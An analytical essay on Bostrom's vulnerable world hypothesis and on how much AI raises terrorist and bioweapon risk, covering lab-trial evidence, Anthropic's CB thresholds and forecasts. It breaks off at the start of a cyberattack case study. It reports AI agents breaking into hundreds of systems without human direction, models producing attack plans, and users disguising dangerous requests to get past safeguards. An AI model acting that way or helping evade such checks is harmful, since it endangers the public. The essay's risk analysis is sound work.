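The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in the 1930s. Bostrom imagines a different history, in which a nuclear bomb requires only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery arranged in a particular way, rather than plutonium or enriched uranium. Governments might ban research in nuclear physics, or try to eliminate all glass, metal or sources of electric current. Societies might split into factions and fight nuclear civil wars, which would end only when nobody could put together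 another bomb from the ruins. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the passage in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*.

Bostrom writes, "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard." The energy itself is cheap. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that electricity with the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost around $50,000, while the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in today's money. As far as anyone knows, there is no cheap way to turn that electricity into such an explosion.

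Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which he says describes the present world, states cannot reliably stop small groups from secretly doing things that nearly everyone abhors, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade.

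Bostrom uses easy nukes as his model of a type-1 vulnerability. The forum summary *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* quotes his definition of this as a technology "so destructive and so easy to use" that, in the default condition, the actions of the "apocalyptic residual" make devastation extremely likely. The residual is the people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom thinks such people exist because humans are very diverse. The encyclopedia entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* quotes his argument that, however self-defeating an action is, "some residual fraction of humans" would choose it.

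The argument therefore holds only if a technology is destructive enough and easy enough to use, at least a few people would use it, and police and international institutions are too weak to stop nearly all of them.

### How ease and destructiveness trade off

Bostrom's type-1 vulnerabilities can include weapons that are very easy to make and weapons that are harder to make but deadlier. He contrasts "very easy nukes" with "moderately easy bio-doom", in which fewer people would succeed but each success would do much more harm.

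Fifteen per cent of the world's population is about 1.2 billion people. Suppose that one in a million people with access to a weapon would carry out one successful attack with it.

| Deaths per use | Uses needed to kill 1.2 billion | People who must have access |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12,000 | 12 billion |
| 1 million | 1,200 | 1.2 billion |
| 10 million | 120 | 120 million |
| 100 million | 12 | 12 million |
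| 1.2 billion | 1 | 1 million |

On these assumptions, bombs that each kill 100,000 people would not kill 15 per cent of humanity even if everyone alive could make one. They could still meet Bostrom's economic definition of devastation, since trade and city life would collapse long before the 12,000 explosions needed to kill that many. A pathogen that kills 1.2 billion people would reach 15 per cent if only a million people had access to it.

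Weaker weapons also give governments more warning. After a tenth city was destroyed, governments would take measures that seem unthinkable now, and some of them might work. With a weapon from the bottom row, the first use would already be the catastrophe, so any lessons would come too late. This is why so much of the debate about type-1 vulnerabilities is about biology, although Bostrom's own example is a bomb.

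### Does any such technology exist?

In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Bostrom says that arguing for the vulnerable world hypothesis is not a primary purpose of his paper. He regards its truth as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. His "easy nukes" thought experiment shows only that the laws of physics could have made nuclear weapons easier to build.

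Nielsen calls such technologies "recipes for ruin". He argues that a simple one could exist even though nobody has stumbled on it yet, because chance explores only a tiny part of what is possible, whereas people who understand a subject can search it in a chosen direction. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Nobody there has ever seen a fire, but once the inhabitants understood enough chemistry, any one of them could start a fire that spread across the planet. In a real case, Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander in the Second World War, wrongly predicted "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

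Such examples show that ignorance of a danger doesn't prove safety, but not how likely the danger is. One could invent an equally vivid planet where every dangerous invention has an easy antidote. Nielsen calls the rough opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis the Friendly World Hypothesis, and says he implicitly believed it for most of his life.

Hanson's objections are more empirical. Many people in technology say that small groups and individuals can do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computers, but Hanson has yet to see a data series showing this trend for any of them. His post quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. It also quotes Anders Sandberg, co-author of the risk-chain model of biological attackers, who plotted an index of weapon lethality and found that it rose ever faster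 up to the hydrogen bomb. But per dollar, a nuclear weapon is about as lethal as an AK-47, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

Kelly's claim is probably too strong. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot killed 149 other people by flying an airliner into a mountain, and it is hard to see how one Roman could have killed as many so reliably, except perhaps with fire. Sandberg's point is better, and it suggests watching for AI that can do the work of a team. If small actors do little damage because heavy weapons need large teams, such AI would weaken that pattern, at least for work done on a computer.

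The absence of a trend is also only weak evidence against a sudden jump. Data on the destructive power of small bombs up to 1944 would not have predicted Hiroshima. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call inferring future risks only from past ones the Lucretius problem, and consider it one of the main obstacles to estimating catastrophic harm from AI. But Hanson is right that people who say there is already a trend should show it.

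Hanson also cites the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law". People can use extreme scenarios to support more government, as Bostrom does, or less, as with a global police state that goes wrong, and Hanson doubts that anyone can weigh one against the other. He recalls that policymakers responded badly to extreme scenarios about nanotechnology, and would rather improve governance in general. His argument is a good reason for caution about drastic remedies, but it is less effective against the hypothesis itself because he assumes that the scenario is unlikely.

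### How many people want mass death

Terrorism databases record people who acted, so they cannot directly measure how many would act if it were easy. They do show that few attackers have tried biological weapons and that apocalyptic groups like Aum Shinrikyo are very unusual. Most terrorists want something that the end of civilisation would not get them, such as territory, revenge or the release of prisoners. The apocalyptic residual, meaning the people who would choose mass destruction if they could, must be much smaller than the number of terrorists, though it may include people who have never joined a group.

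Those who do want many deaths have mostly used simple means. Al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001 with hijacked airliners. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that terrorists favour technologies that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many anticipated AI threats remain hypothetical. This is reassuring about difficult weapons, but if terrorists avoid those for practical reasons, the same reasons would not stop them from using easy nukes, which would be cheap, accessible and reliable.

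The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and shaped President Bush's thinking after 9/11, according to CTC Sentinel (2026). The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at a US Army laboratory, but he died before any trial, so no court tested the evidence. If the FBI was right, one of the few people with all the necessary skill did carry out an attack. However, some of the letters told the reader to take penicillin, which suggests that the sender may not have been trying to kill as many people as possible.

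Airline pilots offer a rough comparison for how often people use a deadly power they already have. Any of them could kill a planeload of passengers by deliberately crashing and dying with them. Between five and ten appear to have done so since 1980, although several of the cases are disputed. There are a few hundred thousand airline pilots in the world, so the rate is on the order of one in a million per year. Airlines screen pilots and usually put two in the cockpit, which should make the rate lower than it would be for the general public. But these pilots seem mostly to have wanted to die, and killing a hundred people in the process is very different from wanting to kill a billion. The share of people who want that is presumably far smaller, but there are no data on how much smaller. If that share were one in a hundred million, every figure in the last column of the table would be a hundred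 times larger.

The share of people who would choose mass destruction can also change. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, a 2026 analysis of wars that do not involve the great powers directly, rates it "likely or probable" that more such wars would increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, mostly because attempts would succeed more often. It gives less confident judgements that attempts would also become more common and more severe, and it reports the most uncertainty about biological attacks.

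### When motive and skill meet

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues that very few people have had both the ability and the wish to make a weapon of mass destruction, and that AI could give the ability to more of those who have the wish. Carpenter and colleagues discuss his argument as an example of how AI might create a risk without historical precedent.

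The Germanwings co-pilot and, if the FBI was right, the sender of the anthrax letters acquired their skills for ordinary reasons and turned to killing afterwards. Such cases are rare because they depend on something going badly wrong in the life of one of a small number of trained people. Many more people could start with the wish to kill and then try to acquire the skill, but this has usually taken too long for them to succeed. AI would mainly shorten the time they need.

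*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper on AI and national security, applies this reasoning to Aum. It argues that similar groups could achieve "far more devastating results" with AI to guide them through design, sourcing and dispersal. It cites AI systems without biological safeguards that already outperform experts on numerous virology benchmarks, and adds that a pathogen, unlike other weapons, copies itself, so a small release can become a worldwide disaster. The argument is right about the stakes, but its phrase "limited expertise" describes Aum poorly, and a benchmark of written questions cannot show whether AI would have supplied the laboratory skill that the cult lacked.

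Some people who intend conventional violence already use AI. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, in 2025 and 2026. According to *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), they said that the group had begun using AI years earlier and now uses it in combat as well as in daily operations. Juelich also describes a test by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, which announced in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks, including mass-casualty bombings. In October 2026, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models had failed a safety test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism. In Montreal, police arrested a teenager on suspicion of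 planning a school attack and allege that he used AI to plan it. The ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, a review of terrorists' use of chatbots, opens with this case.

None of this is about mass destruction in Bostrom's sense, but it refutes the idea that violent people are too backward or too suspicious to use these tools. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects extremists to exploit AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary", above all in propaganda and recruitment. That forecast fits what has happened so far, but it would fail if AI removed the last barrier to one of the worst weapons, because even a single attack with such a weapon would be revolutionary.

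### What the police can stop

To leave Bostrom's default condition, a state would need policing that makes it "virtually impossible" for any individual or small group to commit acts that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. No state comes close, and the threat of punishment does little to deter someone who expects to die.

Even imperfect policing greatly reduces the risk. If the police stopped 99 per cent of attempts, a hundred times as many people could have access without raising the risk. For the deadliest weapon in the table, that means 100 million people instead of one million, but a popular chatbot has more users than that.

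The police also depend on signs of preparation, such as an unusual purchase, a quarrel between accomplices or a boast to a friend. Making a truly easy weapon would leave few signs. An attacker who gets advice from an AI model instead of recruiting a chemist has one fewer accomplice who might talk, though the developer of a closed model may notice the questions. An attacker using a pathogen can also work in a country with weak policing, and the disease will still spread across borders. Bostrom concludes that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require far more preventive policing, including surveillance, and far stronger global governance.

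Attention is also limited, and people disagree about who has focused on the wrong threats. According to CTC Sentinel, senior American officials before 9/11 were so preoccupied with states such as Iraq that they discounted al-Qaeda. *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (Lawson, 2026) partly blames frightening stories about technology for distracting the United States from Islamist terrorism in the late 1990s, and argues that officials are repeating the mistake with AI. These accounts are compatible, and both are reasons not to prepare only for the attack that seems most impressive.

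### Which AI capabilities resemble easy nukes

No present AI capability has all the features of Bostrom's bomb, but some have one or two of them.

| Capability | Damage from one act | Physical steps left to the attacker | Available defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's easy nuke | A city | Putting three common objects together | Almost none |
| Computer attack by AI agents | Usually one organisation, sometimes many that share a supplier | None | Repairing the flaw, backups, disconnecting machines |
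| Pathogen made with AI advice | Anything from nothing to a pandemic | Obtaining it, producing it and spreading it | Checks on DNA orders, disease surveillance, vaccines |
| Bombing or shooting planned with AI | A few deaths to several hundred | Getting the weapon and carrying out the attack | Licensing, informers, guards |

Computer attacks come closest to being easy. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of corporate and government systems without a human attacker directing them. Those breaches were alarming but came nowhere near devastating civilisation. To kill people, an attacker would have to disrupt something that depends on software, such as a hospital or a power grid, and the people who run it can often repair or bypass the software.

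Pathogens come closest to Bostrom's bomb in destructiveness, but an attacker still has to carry out the physical steps. The match would be closer if an attacker could pay an automated laboratory to do them without anyone checking the order. Nielsen adds that whether a recipe for ruin exists depends partly on the state of the world, not only on physics. A virus that could cause a pandemic in one population may do little in another whose immune systems can already fight it. So a society can make itself less vulnerable without controlling who knows what, which it could not do with Bostrom's bomb.

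Governments cannot take back an open-weight model once people have it, just as they could not take back the recipe for a weapon made from glass, metal and a battery.

### The Belfer Center's predictions

On 15 October 2026, Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock, Juelich and colleagues published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* through the Belfer Center, a research centre on international affairs at the Harvard Kennedy School. In a pre-mortem, people assume that something has gone wrong and work out how it probably happened. The paper examines which mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios.

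The evidence is indirect, since no such attack has happened. The Belfer Center's *Technical AI Governance Research*, the web page of Casper's laboratory, describes that evidence as the current state of safety science and three years of criminal misuse of frontier AI systems. Criminal misuse is a reasonable guide to which models are easy to abuse and how people get around safeguards, but it is a less reliable guide to who would attempt mass murder, because most criminals want money and need their victims, or at least the banks, to keep functioning.

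Casper told Pazzanese that a terrorist attack counts as major if it kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or if the damage exceeds $1 billion. The team took these thresholds from laws on frontier AI. The death toll in Bostrom's definition of devastation is more than twenty million times higher, so an attack could fulfil all the predictions and still provide almost no evidence about whether the world is vulnerable in his sense. It would show that someone had both the motive and enough help to cause harm on a scale that terrorists have often reached without AI.

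Casper predicts that a very large AI-enabled attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. The definition requires the attacker to be a terrorist, who can be anyone from a lone individual to an organised group. It leaves out ordinary criminals, whose cases provide much of the evidence.

The focus on cyber, biological and chemical means also leaves out the bombings that Government Accountability Office investigators asked about. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional attacks about as much importance as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to hire terrorism experts. Boko Haram's use of AI supports that advice. If the first attack with more than 50 casualties and a clear role for AI is a bombing, it will meet Casper's threshold for a major AI-enabled event but fall outside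 the nine predictions.

The prediction about models is plausible but hard to disprove. Only an attack aided by a well-safeguarded closed model would contradict it, and after an attack, almost any model the attacker had used would look poorly safeguarded. To test the prediction properly, someone would have to grade the safeguards of each leading model now and keep a record of the grades.

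## How much AI adds to what a malicious person can do

Uplift is the difference AI makes to a person who already has all the other help they could realistically get. If s₁ is the person's chance of success with AI as well as search engines, textbooks and hired help, and s₀ is their chance with everything except the AI, the uplift in their chance of success is s₁ − s₀. A long chatbot conversation on a terrorist's laptop would not show how much the chatbot had helped, because the terrorist might otherwise have found the same advice in a textbook or paid somebody for it.

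Researchers often report the ratio s₁/s₀ instead, which can give a very different impression. An AI that raises someone's chance from one in a million to five in a million multiplies it by five but adds only 0.0004 percentage points. One that raises it from 40 to 60 per cent multiplies it by only 1.5 but adds 20 percentage points.

The definition includes the word "realistically" because some help exists but is out of reach. A good microbiologist would probably help a terrorist more than any chatbot could, but very few would agree to, and some who refused would report the request to the police. A mediocre AI adviser could therefore help a loner a lot while adding nothing for a government that has its own specialists. Other sources of help also keep improving, since search engines now include AI answers and anyone can download older models. Each new model may therefore add little to what was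 available the day before, even as the total added since 2023 keeps growing.

AI can raise any of the four factors in N·p·s·D: the number of people able to attack (N), how often each tries (p), how often they succeed (s), or how much harm each success does (D). Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) judges uplift in real cases by AI's effect on the speed, scale and depth of an attack. Real cases have no control group, so analysts have to guess what the same criminal would have done without AI. A controlled trial avoids this guesswork but usually measures only s.

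### Small gains for many people and large gains for a few

Suppose that ten million novices and 20,000 experts have access to an AI model, and that one person in a million in each group attempts an attack each year. The table compares two hypothetical weapons. The harder one involves a step that novices almost never get past.

| Weapon | Group | Attempts a year | Success without AI | Success with AI | Extra successes a year |
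|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Novices | 10 | 1% | 1.5% | 0.05 |
| Easier | Experts | 0.02 | 20% | 60% | 0.008 |
| Harder | Novices | 10 | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.0004 |
| Harder | Experts | 0.02 | 20% | 60% | 0.008 |

With the easier weapon, raising novices' chance of success by half a percentage point adds about six times as many successes as raising experts' chance by forty points. With the harder weapon, AI makes novices five times as likely to succeed, but the experts' gain adds twenty times as many successes as the novices' gain. In both cases, the group whose chances AI multiplied by more added fewer successes, so a ratio means little without the starting chance of success and the number of attempts.

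The table counts all successful attacks as equally harmful. If an expert's attack killed a hundred times as many people as a novice's, experts would account for more of the harm in both cases. The table also uses the same rate of attempts for both groups, whereas Righetti estimated that capable biologists attempt such attacks ten times as often as other capable science graduates.

### How AI companies describe attackers

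Many AI companies' safety policies describe the kind of malicious person a model might help. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compared the descriptions in twelve developers' policies. Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert" in its section on weapons of mass destruction. Microsoft's distinguishes people with a PhD in a related field from people with a general scientific education. Magic, which makes AI for programmers, has one of the most precise descriptions. Its policy describes a malicious actor with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million worth of computing. The policies of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia include no such description. Zhang adds that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely published no such descriptions, although they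 cannot withdraw a model if they misjudge who it could help.

When the attacker is described vaguely, it is hard for testers to decide how many tries to give a model. They might allow five or a hundred, and count a problem as solved if any try works. A hundred tries would suit an attacker who has plenty of time and money and can recognise the right answer. A novice who can't tell a good answer from a bad one would gain much less from the extra tries.

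Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure (such as premises and equipment), money, and available time. Each attribute has several levels, and testers would choose the attacker's profile before running the test, as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. The profile separates attributes that Sandberg and Nelson's single measure of an attacker's power combines.

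The scheme does not determine which attackers are plausible. Even with three levels per attribute, there would be 729 possible profiles, and choosing among them requires knowledge of terrorists and governments that AI testers may not have. The scheme's main benefit is that outsiders could see the choice and dispute it.

### Anthropic's thresholds for known and novel weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, an existing weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

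The CB-2 threshold concerns novel weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. Anthropic considers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The team's main difficulty is that it needs one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, and a model crosses the threshold if the team could use it in place of that specialist. The policy compares what the team could do with the model to what it could do with the best AI of 2023, so the baseline doesn't rise with each release.

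CB-1 is mostly about N, the number of people with the means to attack, while CB-2 is about a few capable teams whose attacks could succeed more often and do more harm. Anthropic recommends that at CB-1, a developer should be able to argue that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. At CB-2, it recommends that the safeguards also hold against well-funded teams with skilled staff.

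Neither threshold quite fits a rich group with ordinary scientists that wants a known weapon, which is roughly what Aum was. A model that can teach an undergraduate could presumably help such a group too, and the group would have more money and people to get around safeguards that Anthropic designed with individuals in mind.

Anthropic switched on its stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It described this as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out uplift to people with a basic scientific background through testing. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, again "with some uncertainty".

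*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the current version as a single model with two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic again decided the model had not crossed CB-2, and cites an exercise in which scientists had 16 hours to work on a problem with the model. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that the submitted work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. It saved experts a great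 deal of time but did not give them the specialist's judgement on which CB-2 depends.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants Anthropic to say what result would have changed it, and he doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the previous decision, says Anthropic depends on evaluations that need many people. Such evaluations are slow, and their results can depend on who takes part.

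The thresholds have also changed. Anthropic (2026) records in the policy's change log that it added a threshold for help to moderately resourced state programmes in March 2025 and revised the one for novel weapons in May 2026. In February 2026, as Zhang notes, the company could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help such state programmes. Later, stronger models have stayed below CB-2, but that threshold has a different criterion, so "not crossed" in November cannot be compared directly with the doubts in February.

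A model's capability also differs from what a particular user can get out of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the outside firms that vetted them could not have stopped "even CB-1 threat actors". Nearly all of those people were presumably just doing their jobs, but a safeguard that covers only the public website does not protect against a malicious person who gets hired as a contractor.

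Skilled attackers may already be trying to use AI to develop biological weapons. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read Anthropic's September report before its release and saw in it "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. This is one reviewer's interpretation of suspected misuse, and it does not show how much the models helped. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that skilled users can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, so the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including those from honest biologists.

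### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In 2024, RAND and OpenAI tested on paper whether chatbots helped people plan attacks or answer biology questions. Those studies are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are obsolete and participants did not have to make anything work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory.

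Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 39 four-hour sessions. A random draw gave 77 of them access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the classifiers that block dangerous answers switched off. The other 76 had search engines, YouTube and online textbooks, but no AI. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the draw, but nobody taught them laboratory methods or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

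The five tasks together resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was a type used in gene therapy that does not cause disease. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce the virus, and measure RNA. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three of the central tasks, which were keeping the cells alive, assembling the DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

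The trial showed no sign of uplift, but so few people succeeded that it could easily have missed a real effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter to AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rate they observed without AI, a trial of this size had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

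The other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69 per cent of people kept their cells alive and growing, compared with 55 per cent of those without AI, though a gap of that size could be chance. Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 80 and 63 per cent, a gap that is less likely to be chance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on all but one.

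Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that the success rate with AI was typically about 1.4 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. If the estimate is right, the gain is similar to the novices' gain with the easier weapon in the table above. A gain of this size would add the most danger where many beginners try and some already succeed without AI.

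Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second week and the last, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

### Bad advice as well as clumsy hands

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to test the obvious explanation for the weak result, that the novices lacked tacit knowledge. They focused on the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set. Participants could do this step entirely on a computer.

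Of the 60 people in the AI group who asked for materials, only 29 had a plan that could have worked. According to the notebooks, 27 used a wrong combination of pieces in their last attempt, and four others used the wrong method to join the pieces. Twelve of the 29 (41 per cent) finished the task. The original coding had suggested that choosing materials was easy and that most people failed at the laboratory work, because it counted 56 people as having asked for the right pieces, of whom only 21 per cent finished. But many of those 56 had also asked for wrong ones.

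The models had often given wrong advice and responded badly to poorly worded questions. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. This weakens any argument that a lack of practical skill will always hold novices back, since some of the failures that seemed to come from a lack of skill came from a lack of information. But newer models might not have produced many more successes, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, and more than half of them still failed. Measuring how much the better advice helps would require repeating the trial with newer models.

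### Why test scores can overstate the help

AI models do much better at written biology than Hong's novices did in the laboratory. Leading models outscore experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions by PhD-level virologists about problems that arise in laboratory work. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial by researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley, in which novices answered biosecurity questions. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models included OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. Hong's participants also had access to both, but their gain in the laboratory was perhaps 1.4-fold.

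Part of the reason is that experts write the tests in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Tests also give the model a well-defined problem, but in a laboratory somebody has to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics laboratories, giving them the records available at the time and comparing their choices with the scientists'. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the scoring criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The test is small and each agent had one try per task, but Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2 showed a similar weakness in judgement.

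How much practical skill matters depends on which skill an attack requires. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without a teacher, and a whole procedure in weeks or months. Learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They argue that biosecurity specialists who treat these skills as a single barrier overstate it. Hong's results partly support them, because more than half the people without AI grew cells, which experts had expected to be hard. But very few of the same people completed all three central tasks in eight weeks, so learning the basic techniques separately did not get most of them through the procedure.

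The written tests and Hong's trial covered only part of what an attacker has to do. The trial provided the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to buy anything suspicious, hide from the police, combine the tasks into one project, or spread anything.

### Why trials can understate it

Hong's participants used models from mid-2025, and leading models have become much more capable since then. They had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment is an obvious thing to ask about. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more practice might not have helped much, but the participants who were struggling may have chosen to use the models more.

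The participants worked for an hourly wage and a bonus, and they were not allowed to study at home. A committed attacker could work all day for years, as Aum's members did, and could learn from each failure. The danger also comes from the few people AI enables to succeed rather than from the average novice. If AI enabled one person in a hundred to succeed and did nothing for the rest, the average would barely change, and a trial of 153 people would probably miss the effect. Among millions of users, the same rate would mean tens of thousands of people.

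Automation could make the practical barrier less important. NTI's *Risky Business* describes cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions over the internet and machines carry out the experiment, and argues that they remove the need for years of hands-on training. An attacker who used one would depend much more on the quality of the AI's instructions and much less on manual skill, but would also have to get an order past the company that runs the machines.

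### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

No trial can measure the chance of an actual epidemic, so some researchers ask experts to estimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), asking 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records to estimate the yearly risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent when experts assumed that AI models had gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

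Most of the experts questioned did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030, but o3 had done so by the time the study appeared. The same model was later among those that gave Hong's novices no clear gain. This is a good reason to doubt that the test score justified a fivefold increase in estimated risk, though the experts' estimate considered several abilities together and covered skilled attackers as well as beginners.

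The Forecasting Research Institute later asked forecasters to predict the results of Hong's trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the generalists predicted more accurately than the specialists in biosecurity and virology. Both groups expected more success than the trial found. In a survey that Hong and colleagues cite, the predicted success rates were 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. After learning the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028.

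They also predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. That would follow if novices working in laboratories accounted for a quarter of the total risk, since multiplying that quarter by five doubles the whole. On the same assumption, the 1.4-fold gain from Hong's pooled analysis would raise the total by about 10 per cent. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, but their answer implies that most of the risk does not depend on how well a beginner performs in the laboratory.

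In the 2025 study, the experts expected safeguards to undo nearly all of the increase. Their median estimate fell back to 0.4 per cent if governments required companies to screen orders for custom DNA and if AI developers kept their models closed and well protected against attempts to get round refusals. The forecast therefore depends on how long the most capable models stay closed and whether less careful developers catch up.

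## Everyday crime, and one person attacking at the scale of many

A country may suffer a million attacks in a year because a million people each make one, or because a hundred people each make ten thousand. Burglary on that scale takes many burglars, since each can break into only one house at a time, but spam has always needed only a few people because a program sends the messages. AI agents reduce the number of people needed to commit other kinds of crime at scale, including some that used to need a person's attention at every step.

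Suppose that a thousand people have a tool, that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning to crime with it in a given year, and that each criminal can carry out one attack a year. The expected number of attacks is one a year. If the tool lets each criminal run a thousand agents that make one attack each, the expected number rises to a thousand, although the expected number of criminals is still one. In the expected-harm formula, N·p·s·D, only p has changed. The attacks are also concentrated in certain years. In more than a third of years nobody turns to crime, and in the others there are at least a thousand attacks. Police who count suspects would see no difference between the two tools until the attacks began. A single arrest would then stop a thousand attacks.

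### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut makes software that schools, libraries and offices use to manage printing and charge for it. On 27 August 2026, the company disclosed two serious flaws that attackers were already exploiting and released an emergency fix. Four days later, somebody began using AI to attack customers who had not installed the fix.

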